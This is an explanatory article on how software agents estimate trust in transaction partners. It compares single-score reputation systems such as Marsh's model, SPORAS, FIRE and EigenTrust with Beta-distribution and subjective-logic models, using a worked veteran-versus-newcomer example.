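# Single trust scores and trust as a probability distribution: how agents decide whom to transact with

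## What does it mean to record trust as a number or as a distribution?

A software agent that buys a service, or hands part of its task to another agent, usually has several possible partners and controls none of them. It cannot see how often a partner's work is correct, and most of what it can see (a listing, a price, a claimed skill) comes from the partner itself. A trust model helps the agent choose by using records of past transactions to estimate how each candidate will behave in the next one. Computer scientists have built such models since the 1990s and still disagree about what form the estimate should take. Some models record trust as a scalar score, a single number for how far a candidate can be relied on. Others record it as a probability distribution, which also reflects how much evidence supports the estimate.

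*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported more than 138 million payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request in digital dollars. Very little of this is agents shopping. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classed 21% of 136.7 million such payments as fictitious and another 64% as internal to clusters of linked wallets. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) estimated that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 on three blockchains. Payment companies are preparing for more agent payments, and Mastercard launched a service for payments among agents in June, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

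The chooser is the agent that has to decide, and the provider is the agent it judges; in the literature they are called the "trustor" and "trustee". A witness is a third agent that reports its own experience with a provider. Trust is one chooser's estimate of a provider, while reputation is an estimate built from many agents' reports. *Reputation assessment*, by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, draws roughly the same distinction. *The Confidence Game* (2026) instead uses "reputation" for a single user's belief about an AI agent's honesty and ability. In its model, the user can do a task herself or pay the agent to try it, and she revises her belief after every outcome.

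Many computer scientists start from a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, quoted in *A Classification of Trust Systems* (Ries, Kangasharju and Mühlhäuser, 2006). He defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that an agent will perform some action, where the truster has a stake in the action and must judge before being able to check. This definition makes trust a single number, but researchers still disagree about whether the truster should also record how strongly the evidence supports that number.

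*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) distinguishes a provider's true reliability, the probability that its result on some class of tasks is correct, from its advertised capability, which the provider can set as it likes. Evidence of reliability matters because the chooser sees only the advertisement. Errors also compound when agents delegate down a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is correct only about 61% of the time.

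### A veteran and a newcomer

An agent needs a document translated and finds two providers at the same price. One is a veteran that has done 98 jobs, 79 well and 19 badly. The other is a newcomer that has done three, all well.

The simplest score is the share of good outcomes. The veteran scores 79/98, or 0.81, and the newcomer scores 3/3, or 1.00, so the newcomer ranks first. This ranking looks wrong, or at least hasty, because a provider that fails half its jobs still has a one-in-eight chance of starting with three successes.

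A chooser can treat the provider's success rate as an unknown quantity $x$ and ask which values of $x$ the record makes plausible. Call the number of good outcomes $r$ and the number of bad ones $s$; the pair $(r, s)$ is the chooser's evidence counts. Before any evidence arrives, suppose the chooser considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior, with density $f(x) = 1$. If the true rate is $x$ and the jobs are independent, the probability of seeing exactly this record is

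$$P(r, s \mid x) = \binom{r+s}{r}\, x^r (1-x)^s .$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, then divides by the total so that the area under the curve is 1:

$$f(x \mid r, s) = \frac{x^r (1-x)^s}{\int_0^1 t^r (1-t)^s \, dt} .$$

The binomial coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) derive the same distribution in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* and interpret it as "a probability of a probability". A plainer name is the reliability distribution, meaning the chooser's probability distribution over the provider's unknown success rate.

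For the newcomer the calculation is short enough to do by hand. With $r = 3$ and $s = 0$ the density is $4x^3$. The average of $x$ under this density is 4/5 and the average of $x^2$ is 2/3, so the variance is $2/3 - 16/25$, about 0.027, and the standard deviation about 0.16. For any record, the average of the reliability distribution (the posterior mean) and its variance are

$$m = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{m(1-m)}{r+s+3} .$$

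The veteran's distribution is Beta(80, 20), with a mean of 80/100 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. The newcomer's is Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 4/5. Both means are exactly 0.80, so the newcomer's clear lead disappears when the two are compared by posterior mean.

The newcomer and the veteran both score 0.80, but the newcomer's true success rate is much less certain. It has about a 6% chance of being below 0.5, compared with less than one in a billion for the veteran. It also has a 34% chance of being above 0.9, compared with about 0.2% for the veteran. An agent that compares only the scores can't take either difference into account.

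The update also works one outcome at a time. The uniform prior is itself a Beta distribution, Beta(1, 1). Each good outcome adds one to the first parameter, and each bad outcome adds one to the second. The newcomer's mean rose from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.75, then 0.80 over its three jobs. A failure on the next job would lower it to 0.67, whereas the same failure would lower the veteran's mean only from 0.80 to 0.79.

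The exact tie depends on the prior. A chooser that begins with Beta(2, 2), a mild expectation of middling success rates, gets 0.79 for the veteran and 0.71 for the newcomer. One that begins with Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on very good and very bad providers, gets 0.80 for the veteran and 0.88 for the newcomer. The veteran's score barely changes, but the newcomer's score, and therefore the ranking, depends largely on what the chooser assumed before the first job.

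Papers differ on whether to add one to each count. Ries and colleagues use $r+1$ and $s+1$ as the parameters of the beta distribution. Taylor and colleagues, describing Jøsang and Ismail's early Beta Reputation System, use the bare counts. This would give the newcomer Beta(3, 0), which is not a proper distribution. Wang and colleagues start from a uniform prior but then use the raw ratio $r/(r+s)$ as the expected value, which is not the mean of the distribution they derived. These choices change the veteran's score by less than 0.01, but they can raise the newcomer's from 0.80 to 1.00.

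The derivation also assumes that a provider has one fixed success rate. Wang and colleagues state that in their model an agent's trustworthiness does not respond to incentives or vary between customers. A success rate can also vary with the task. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) objects that a single global score treats an agent as equally trustworthy at everything, which is false of specialised agents, and considers one score per skill instead. Replacing the global score with a distribution would not solve this problem, because a Beta distribution over pooled tasks can be very narrow around an average that doesn't match the agent's success rate on any of them.

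### Two meanings of "distribution"

People who propose to "keep the whole distribution" may mean either of two distributions. The outcome distribution gives the probability of each possible result of a single transaction. The reliability distribution describes the chooser's uncertainty about the provider's success rate.

The veteran and the newcomer have different reliability distributions but the same outcome distribution. For both, the chance that the next job goes well equals the posterior mean, so the outcome distribution is 80% good and 20% bad.

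The two kinds of spread add up to the total variance of the next outcome. If a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, that variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for either provider. For the veteran, about 0.158 of this comes from the unevenness of the veteran's own work and 0.002 from the chooser's ignorance of the true rate. For the newcomer, the split is 0.133 and 0.027. Ignorance thus accounts for about 1% of the variance for the veteran and 17% for the newcomer. Seeing more jobs will reduce the chooser's ignorance but not the unevenness of the provider's work.

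A provider's results can vary widely when the chooser is nearly certain of its reliability, and they can be constant when the chooser is very uncertain. A provider with 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures succeeds about half the time, and the chooser knows that rate to within about half a percentage point. A file converter, on the other hand, may run fixed code that handles a given format either every time or never, so its results do not vary. A chooser that has never tried it may have no idea which, and its reliability distribution then has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, a shape that a uniform prior does not produce. One trial is enough to move all the weight to the correct value.

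The variance of a single outcome is easy to confuse with the chooser's doubt because the Beta model ties them together. In the variance formula, the chooser's doubt is $m(1-m)$, the variance of a single outcome, divided by the number of past outcomes plus three. The standard deviation is 0.14 after five successes and five failures, and 0.08 after ten successes. Wang and colleagues build the same link into certainty, their measure of how much the evidence has narrowed the distribution. They require certainty to rise as evidence accumulates at a fixed success ratio, and to fall as a fixed number of outcomes becomes more evenly mixed. Low certainty can therefore come from a thin record or a mixed one, and the chooser cannot tell which from the certainty value alone.

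### From a label to a full distribution

Several forms fall between a bare label and a full distribution. Here is how each would represent the two providers, starting from the uniform prior.

| Form | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Label ("trustworthy" from 0.75 up) | trustworthy | trustworthy |
| Number (posterior mean) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Number with a count | 0.80 from 98 outcomes | 0.80 from 3 outcomes |
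| Interval with 90% of the reliability distribution | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| Opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.00, 0.40 |
| Beta distribution | Beta(80, 20) | Beta(4, 1) |

Subjective logic records trust as an opinion, which consists of three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one, plus a base rate for what to expect without evidence. A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two kinds of result, such as five grades from "very bad" to "very good". The table has no row for the Dirichlet because the record of the two providers distinguishes only good from bad.

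Most of the information in the rows is added in one step, when a count joins the number. Anyone who knows the prior can use 0.80 and 98 outcomes to recover the 79 successes (0.80 × 100 − 1), and from them the opinion and the whole Beta curve, but 0.80 alone isn't enough to recover any of these. Wang and colleagues give the example of one good outcome in two and 100 in 200, which a lone probability records as 0.5 in both cases. So for records of good and bad outcomes, choosing between "a number" and "a distribution" means choosing whether to keep one number or two. Saving the space of one number is hardly a reason to drop it, so the serious arguments for a lone number have to concern what happens when somebody reads the score or passes it on.

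Some systems discard the spread of the ratings. FIRE, for example, rates interactions from −1 to 1 and keeps the mean. Taylor and colleagues observe that this is equivalent to using a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and ignoring its standard deviation. They also note that even models that compute a distribution typically give users a single number.

A single number also may not be a probability. Ries and colleagues sort trust values by meaning as well as by form. Stephen Marsh, whose work they call seminal, calculates trust in a given situation by multiplying the situation's utility, its importance and a general trust in the partner, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of success. In models that only rank agents, a value is meaningful only when compared with enough other agents' values.

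The two numbers in a Beta distribution over all of an agent's work also leave out the kind of task and the quality of the checking, which a chooser may want to know. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for marketplaces where agents bid for tasks, gives the example of an established agent with 500 debugging tasks and a 92% success rate, and a newer entrant with 50 debugging tasks at 88%. The newer entrant is the better choice for a security audit under the framework, because human experts verified its 30 audits, while the established agent has only 10, checked by automated scanners.

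### Three senses of "interpretable"

The usual argument for the simpler forms is that people can interpret them. "Interpretable" can mean at least three things, and a record may be interpretable in one sense but not in the others.

One standard for a trust record is whether a person or program can read it and act on it without training. Ries and colleagues say that labels and short scales have this advantage because human users can easily assign and understand them. A distribution written as "Beta(80, 20)" does badly by this standard.

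A reader should also be able to trace the record to its evidence. TidalTrust, a model for social networks, uses trust values from 1 to 10, which are easy to read but can't be traced this way. Each participant's node combines the ratings it has collected and passes on one value, so the person at the end of the chain cannot tell whose ratings went into the result. Evidence counts are a little more traceable, since they show that the veteran's 0.80 is based on 98 jobs, but not which jobs or who judged them.

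A record can also be open to challenge, so that somebody can dispute an entry and get it corrected. The veteran might claim that five of its 19 failures came from corrupted files that customers sent. Checking this requires finding the five transactions, which neither 0.80 nor Beta(80, 20) identifies. If the claim is right, someone who holds the counts can easily remove the five failures, which gives Beta(80, 15) and a mean of 0.84. Someone who holds only the 0.80 cannot make the correction, because its size depends on how many outcomes the score is based on.

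A full ledger of transactions would be the easiest record to challenge, but also the most tedious to read. On today's payment networks, even a full ledger would not be enough to judge a provider. Hodge points out that agent registries rely on participants to voluntarily declare who owns an address, and that most don't. Ling and colleagues add that the blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment, so a provider's 98 recorded sales could all be one party paying itself.

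## How do single-number systems work, and why do designers want one number?

Someone choosing between the two translators will hire one of them or neither. A single score makes that decision simple, because the chooser can hire whoever scores higher, provided the score is high enough. But trust models calculate the score in quite different ways, and they do not all rank the veteran and the newcomer in the same order.

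### A score and a threshold

Stephen Marsh's model of 1994 puts trust on a scale that runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including 1. It has three layers. Basic trust is the chooser's general disposition to trust. General trust is its trust in a particular provider. Situational trust is its trust in that provider for a particular job. In a later textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh calculates it as

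$$\text{situational trust} = \text{utility} \times \text{importance} \times \text{estimated general trust} .$$

Utility is what the chooser stands to gain from the job, and importance is how much it wants the job done. A level-headed chooser might estimate its general trust by averaging its past experiences with the provider in similar situations, while an optimist might use the best of them. If the chooser knows nothing about the provider, it uses its basic trust.

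The chooser then works out how much trust the job needs:

$$\text{cooperation threshold} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence}} \times \text{importance} ,$$

and goes ahead if situational trust is higher. Suppose a translation has utility 0.9 and importance 0.8, and the chooser's general trust in the veteran is 0.8. Situational trust is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. With a perceived risk of 0.3 and a perceived competence of 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, so the chooser hires the veteran.

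Importance multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it cancels, and the chooser hires whenever utility times general trust exceeds risk divided by competence. Marsh also considered a threshold that divides by importance instead, reasoning that an urgent job has to get done even by a less trusted partner. In that version, importance does affect the decision.

The multiplication also mixes facts about the job into a number that seems to describe the provider. General trust of 0.64 and an importance of 1 would give the same 0.58. The formula doesn't work for negative inputs, because a distrusted provider and a harmful job, each scored −0.5, give a positive product. *And so, to Calculations* avoids this by assuming that utility and importance lie between 0 and 1.

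### Running scores and weighted averages

Marsh's chooser relies on its own experience, whereas marketplaces pool the reports of many buyers. The simplest way to combine these reports is to add them up. eBay's early system counted each rating as +1, 0 or −1 and published the sum, which would give the veteran 60 and the newcomer 3.

SPORAS, a system that Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, designed for such marketplaces, keeps a running score instead. A new rating $W$, between 0.1 and 1, changes a user's reputation $R$ to

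$$R' = R + \frac{1}{\theta}\, \Phi(R)\, R_{\text{rater}} \left( W - \frac{R}{D} \right) .$$

$D$ is the top of the scale, and $R/D$ is the rating expected from the user's current reputation. A better rating than expected raises the score and a worse one lowers it, much like a chess player's Elo rating after a game. Ratings from reputable users count for more. The constant $\theta$ limits how far any one rating can move the score, and the damping factor $\Phi$ falls from about 1 for users with low reputations to ½ at the top of the scale. On a scale of 3,000 with $\theta = 10$, a perfect rating from a user at 1,500 raises a score of 600 by about 120 points and a score of 2,400 by less than 30.

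The system needs only the current score to apply the next update. It doesn't have to store the number of ratings or their order, and a reader can't tell from a score of 2,400 whether it rests on 30 ratings or 300. SPORAS does compute a separate measure of the score's reliability.

The scale also has a floor at the beginner's score, because Zacharia and Maes argue that a user who fell below it would drop the identity and register again. As a result, the lowest score covers both honest beginners and users who have behaved badly, so others treat beginners with suspicion and offer them poorer deals. Zacharia and Maes regard this as an economic inefficiency and suggest that a marketplace could reduce it by disallowing anonymity or by letting beginners pay for a higher starting score.

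FIRE, the model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed, draws on four sources. They are the chooser's own dealings, reports from witnesses, rules about roles (such as trusting any agent that has the same owner), and references that the provider has collected from past partners. For each source FIRE takes a weighted mean of ratings $v_i$ between −1 and 1:

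$$T = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i v_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}, \qquad \text{with } \omega_i = e^{-\Delta t_i / \lambda} \text{ for the chooser's own ratings.}$$

$\Delta t_i$ is the age of a rating and $\lambda$ sets how quickly old ratings fade.

If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and all ratings weigh the same, the veteran's mean is 60/98, or 0.61, and the newcomer's is 1.00. Recency weights leave the newcomer at 1.00. But if a rating loses half its weight with every ten further jobs, the veteran scores 0.99 when its 19 failures came first and −0.47 when they came last. Favoring recent ratings is sensible if the veteran's work has changed over time, but it leaves the 98 ratings with only as much weight as about 15 fresh ones. Taylor and colleagues also point out that an old job in the same context may be more informative than a recent one in a different context.

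The mean also leaves out the standard deviation of the ratings. With equal weights, this is 0.79 for the veteran and zero for the newcomer, whose three ratings are all perfect. Adding the standard deviation would therefore not warn the chooser about the newcomer, and might even reassure it. The chooser would need the number of ratings to see how little evidence supports the newcomer's score.

FIRE does in fact compute a second number, a reliability, from both the number and the spread of the ratings:

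$$\rho = \left( 1 - e^{-\gamma \sum_i \omega_i} \right) \left( 1 - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\, |v_i - T|}{\sum_i \omega_i} \right) .$$

The first factor grows with the total weight of the ratings, at a rate the designer sets with $\gamma$. The second shrinks as ratings scatter around the mean. FIRE uses these reliabilities to weight its four sources in the overall score. With equal weights and $\gamma = 0.2$, the veteran's reliability is 0.69 and the newcomer's is 0.45. With $\gamma = 0.69$, the veteran's stays at 0.69 and the newcomer's rises to 0.87, so three jobs now appear to be better evidence than 98. Because reliability combines the amount of evidence and its consistency into one number, whether a thin record ranks above a mixed one depends on $\gamma$.

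### EigenTrust on three agents

EigenTrust pools all agents' reports, weighting each report by the reputation of the agent who made it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, where every agent (a "peer") both provides and downloads files, and some peers hand out fakes (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

An example network has three agents: the chooser A, the veteran V and the newcomer N. As before, A has had 79 good and 19 bad dealings with V, and 3 good dealings with N. V has had 10 good dealings with A and none with N. N has had 2 good dealings with A, and 1 good and 3 bad dealings with V.

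Each agent $i$ first computes a local score for every other agent $j$, the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. A gives V 60 and N 3. V gives A 10 and N 0. N gives A 2 and V −2. Because these scores are differences rather than rates, they reward volume. A provider with 600 successes and 400 failures would get 200 from A, over three times V's score, despite having twice the failure rate.

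The next step sets negative scores to zero and divides each agent's scores by their total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij}, 0)} .$$

A now places 60/63, or 0.95, of its trust in V and 0.05 in N. V and N each place all of theirs in A. Without this step, malicious agents could give one another arbitrarily high scores. But V now gives N, a stranger, the same zero that N gives V, which did three of N's four jobs badly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. N's complaint never reaches A, and V's final value would be the same if N had suffered 300 bad jobs instead of three. N can still consult its own counts before dealing with V again, but other agents cannot.

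The last step repeatedly multiplies the vector of the agents' current global values, $t$, by $C^{\mathsf{T}}$, where $C$ is the matrix of normalised scores. Each round gives every agent the sum of the trust that others place in it, weighted by those agents' own values. In most networks the values settle down whatever the starting point, but in this small one, if all three agents start at 1/3, A's value alternates between 0.67 and 0.33 for ever, because all trust flows out of A in one round and back in the next.

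Pre-trusted peers fix this. They are agents that the designers have reason to trust from the outset, such as the first members of the network. A vector $p$ divides one unit of trust among them, and each round becomes

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\, C^{\mathsf{T}} t^{(k)} + a\, p .$$

If A is the only pre-trusted peer and $a = 0.2$, the values develop as follows.

| Round | A | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
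| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

After about 20 rounds, the values are within 0.01 of the limit. Larger networks usually need fewer rounds. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 peers, and its values settled in under ten.

An agent with no positive score for anyone trusts the pre-trusted peers by default. These peers also limit the damage from a closed group of agents that vouch only for each other. If V and N praised only one another, plain multiplication would reduce A's trust to zero, while the extra term keeps it at 0.2. All this depends on the designers picking the right peers. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a pre-trusted peer must not belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few.

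### The case for one number

Designers knew about most of the losses in these systems but accepted them partly because a single score is enough to rank any group of providers. With two numbers, the ranking can be unclear. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, ask whether a chooser should prefer an agent with a trust value of 0.6 and a reliability of 1, or one with 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. FIRE's output leaves the same question open for the two translators. Marsh's threshold, by contrast, produces a decision, and Pinyol and Sabater-Mir would reserve the name "trust model" for models that do so. A threshold is also easy to write into a program or a contract, for instance as a rule to pay deposits only to providers above 0.75.

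A single score also saves raters time and effort. Zacharia and Maes write that, for this reason, reducing trustworthiness to one value was "instrumental in the success of these mechanisms" on the big auction sites. They nevertheless consider reputation multidimensional. A Unix guru, for example, may deserve a high reputation on Linux questions and a low one on Microsoft's systems.

A network without a central server has limited capacity for messages. Kamvar and colleagues therefore designed EigenTrust with minimal overhead in computation, storage and messages as one of their requirements. They argue that earlier systems either consulted only a few peers or congested the network by collecting everybody's scores at every query. In EigenTrust, an agent can ask for one finished value, which several other peers compute independently. A majority vote resolves any disagreement.

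In *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh argues that trust models have become too complex for anyone without a doctorate in mathematics to decipher. If the maths is too hard for the people the model is supposed to work for, he asks, "what use is it?" He grants that people happily rely on spacecraft and self-driving cars that they don't understand. But people trust one another every day and are fairly good at it, so he sees no reason why a system that helps them do so should be a black box.

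A scalar can also require fewer assumptions. A set of ratings has a mean whether the ratings cluster, form two groups or follow no familiar curve, whereas the Beta model assumes independent successes and failures at a fixed rate. A chooser can also use means to combine opinions that have different forms. According to Taylor and colleagues, it can pool opinions by adding their parameters only when all of them have the same form, but it can compute an expected value from each and combine those.

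Some of these arguments support a single number less strongly than they seem to. Zacharia and Maes want to spare buyers effort, but a site can keep separate counts of good and bad ratings even if buyers only click "good" or "bad". Marsh wants simple mathematics, but adding one to a count is simpler than his own formulas. Keeping message traffic low doesn't rule out a second number either, although EigenTrust does need a single weight for each link because of how its multiplication works. The argument from ranking is harder to answer. An agent must eventually put its options in order, whatever it stores, and if a model outputs two numbers, the ranking still has to be done elsewhere.

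### Numbers without a scale

Scores from different models are comparable only if they measure the same thing on known scales. The same records for the veteran and the newcomer give the following results.

| Score | Veteran | Newcomer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | 60 | 3 | veteran |
| Share of good outcomes | 0.81 | 1.00 | newcomer |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
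| FIRE mean, equal weights | 0.61 | 1.00 | newcomer |
| EigenTrust in the network above | 0.42 | 0.02 | veteran |

FIRE's 0.61 is the share of good outcomes on a different scale, so anyone who knows the scale can convert it back to that share. EigenTrust's 0.42 cannot be converted into a success rate, because it also depends on the size of the network and the designers' settings. The values of all agents add up to one, so the average in a network of 1,000 is 0.001, and it halves if the network doubles. Raising $a$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the veteran's value from 0.42 to 0.32 with no change in any agent's behaviour.

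Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust's normalised scores have no absolute interpretation, so two providers with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. A contract that required a score of at least 0.4 would make little sense, since new agents joining could push a provider below that threshold.

EigenTrust values can be read as a ranking, which was enough for their original purpose of helping a peer choose among several sources for a file. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, choosing sources by these values markedly reduced downloads of fake files, even when up to 70% of the peers formed a malicious group. But an agent that needs a contract translated may prefer to hire nobody if even the best candidate fails too often, and a ranking doesn't show how often candidates fail.

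In a model by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, which Ries and colleagues describe, agents use labels such as "trustworthy" and "very trustworthy". These labels are easy to read, but two agents may mean different things by the same one. To interpret a witness's labels, the chooser therefore needs past cases in which both labelled the same agent. The model uses the difference between their labels to adjust the witness's later recommendations.

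### Several qualities in one sum

A provider may be cheap and accurate but late. Single-number systems usually combine such qualities in a weighted average. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir give the example of judging sellers 80% on price and 20% on delivery time. By that formula, a seller with 0.95 for price and 0.20 for delivery scores 0.80, the same as a seller with 0.80 for both.

The average assumes that a good price makes up for late delivery, and at the same rate however late the delivery is. That may be roughly right for a buyer with time to spare, but if the buyer has a deadline, no discount makes up for a translation that arrives after the meeting. The average also assumes that one set of weights suits everyone who reads the score. With equal weights, the first seller drops to 0.58 while the second stays at 0.80. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about a delivery service rated for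 timeliness and politeness: a chooser that does not care about politeness should look only at timeliness. It cannot do that if it receives only the total.

Averaging also hides whether failures coincide. Suppose two translators are each on time in 80% of jobs and accurate in 80%. One is late on exactly the jobs it gets wrong, so 80% of its jobs are both on time and accurate. The other is never late and wrong on the same job, so only 60% of its jobs are both. Any weighted average of timeliness and accuracy gives the two translators the same score, and the separate averages that FIRE provides for each quality don't distinguish them either. An agent choosing a translator for work that must be both on time and accurate has to count the jobs that were both.

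## How do models that keep a whole distribution work?

A trust score of 0.5 could come from two outcomes or 200, so Wang and colleagues argue that a trust record should hold a certainty as well as a probability. An agent can then pass over a provider it knows too little about, even one with a high probability of success. Most models that do this start from the Beta distribution or a close relative, but they differ in what counts as doubt and how quickly old outcomes should lose weight.

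### The Beta Reputation System

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a rating centre that keeps two totals for each provider, $r$ for the satisfaction buyers have reported and $s$ for their dissatisfaction. These totals define a Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$.

Buyers don't have to call a job simply good or bad. Each gives a value $v$ from −1 to 1, which the centre splits into

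$$r = \frac{w(1+v)}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{w(1-v)}{2} ,$$

where $w$ is the weight of the rating. With a weight of 1, a fairly satisfied buyer's 0.5 adds 0.75 to $r$ and 0.25 to $s$. To combine ratings from several buyers, the centre adds them up. It then publishes

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{r-s}{r+s+2} ,$$

which is the posterior mean stretched onto a scale from −1 to 1. The veteran and the newcomer both get 0.60. Jøsang and Ismail publish this number because they consider the full curve ideal for calculation but less suitable for human readers.

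The weight $w$ can rise with the value of the sale, which keeps trivial sales from dominating a provider's rating. But the spread of the distribution then no longer shows how much evidence the buyer has. One satisfactory job with a weight of 20 gives Beta(21, 1), whose standard deviation is 0.04, the same as the veteran's after 98 jobs. Although the buyer of a large contract may care twenty times as much about the result, this distribution is still based on only one job.

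Jøsang and Ismail also add a forgetting factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Each time a rating $(r_i, s_i)$ arrives, the centre first shrinks both totals:

$$r \leftarrow \delta r + r_i, \qquad s \leftarrow \delta s + s_i .$$

A rating followed by $n$ others therefore has $\delta^n$ times the weight of a fresh one. At $\delta = 1$ the centre gives every rating full weight, and at $\delta = 0$ it counts only the last one. In one of their examples, a provider gets 25 perfect ratings and then 25 of the worst possible. With $\delta = 1$, its published rating falls back to 0 only after all 25 bad ones. With $\delta = 0.9$, it drops below 0 after seven bad ratings and ends at −0.72.

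### Opinions

Jøsang's subjective logic turns the same evidence counts into an opinion, with belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2} .$$

The 2 is the weight of the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), whose parameters add up to 2. Uncertainty is the share of the distribution's total weight that comes from the prior rather than evidence. It is 2/100 for the veteran and 2/5 for the newcomer.

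The expected value gives part of the uncertainty back to the provider. How much depends on the base rate $a$, the success rate the chooser expects from a provider without a record:

$$E = b + a\,u .$$

With a base rate of 0.5, the veteran's opinion of (0.79, 0.19, 0.02) gives a score of 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.80. The newcomer's opinion of (0.60, 0, 0.40) gives 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.80. The scores are equal, but the opinions show that a quarter of the newcomer's score comes from the base rate, compared with about 1% of the veteran's.

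A different base rate therefore changes the newcomer's score much more than the veteran's. Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, suggest setting the base rate to the average score of the whole community, so that it follows the quality of the market. In a market where 90% of jobs go well, the newcomer would score 0.96 and the veteran 0.81. At a base rate of 0.3, the newcomer would score 0.72 and the veteran still 0.80. Jøsang and Haller add that designers can shift the base rate to make the market easier or harder to enter.

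The conversion to an opinion loses no information, because $r = 2b/u$ and $s = 2d/u$. For the newcomer, $r$ is 2 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 3, the original number of successes. An opinion with no uncertainty is an ordinary probability, as if it came from unlimited evidence. When the uncertainty is 1, only the base rate is left.

Opinions are useful mainly because subjective logic has rules for combining them with "and", "or" and "not". A chooser could hold one opinion about a translator's accuracy and another about its punctuality, and multiply them to get an opinion about both. The product of two Beta-distributed rates is not generally Beta-distributed, so subjective logic approximates it with an opinion that has the right expected value but possibly the wrong spread. The multiplication also treats the two qualities as independent. In the earlier example, it would give both translators about 0.64,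 although the true figure is 0.80 for the one whose failures always coincided and 0.60 for the one whose failures never did.

Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *M-STAR*, used a relative of subjective logic called CertainTrust to score Debian Linux software packages by the security flaws they were likely to have in future. A CertainTrust opinion consists of the most likely value $t$, a certainty $c$ and an initial expectation $f$, with

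$$E = t\,c + (1-c)\,f .$$

If certainty is one minus Jøsang's uncertainty and the initial expectation is 0.5, the newcomer has $t = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, and again scores 0.80. This separates the newcomer's record so far (every job went well) from how much weight that record should get.

### Certainty when the evidence conflicts

Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on how many outcomes the chooser has seen. Four successes give 2/6, or 0.33, and so do two successes and two failures. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, object that mixed results should leave a chooser less certain than unanimous ones. They measure certainty by how far the reliability distribution $f(x)$ departs from the uniform one:

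$$c = \frac{1}{2} \int_0^1 \left| f(x) - 1 \right| dx .$$

The integral gives the total area between the curve and the flat line at 1. The parts above and below the line are equal, because both densities enclose an area of 1, so halving the total avoids counting the same difference twice. Certainty is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as evidence grows at a fixed success ratio.

Wang and Singh explain the idea with a bin of ten balls, each black or white. The chooser knows that at least four are white and at least two are black, so the share of white balls must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. If every value in that range is equally likely, the formula gives a certainty of 0.6, which matches the six balls out of ten whose colours are known.

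For the newcomer, the density $4x^3$ rises above 1 at $x = 0.63$. The certainty is the area between the curve and the flat line from $x = 0.63$ to $x = 1$, which is 0.63 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.47. For the veteran, numerical integration gives a certainty of about 0.80.

With four outcomes, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Record | Wang and Singh's certainty | One minus Jøsang's uncertainty |
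|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 0 bad | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 3 good, 1 bad | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 2 good, 2 bad | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Wang and Singh's own comparison lists 0.80 for Jøsang because it uses an earlier version of his formula, which also ignores conflict.

Wang and Singh's measure of certainty can fall as evidence accumulates. After ten failures it is 0.72, and if ten successes follow, it drops to 0.56. Jøsang's uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.09 over those ten successes, so by his measure the chooser has become more sure. Wang and Singh consider the drop in certainty intuitive, since conflicting evidence can shake a person's beliefs.

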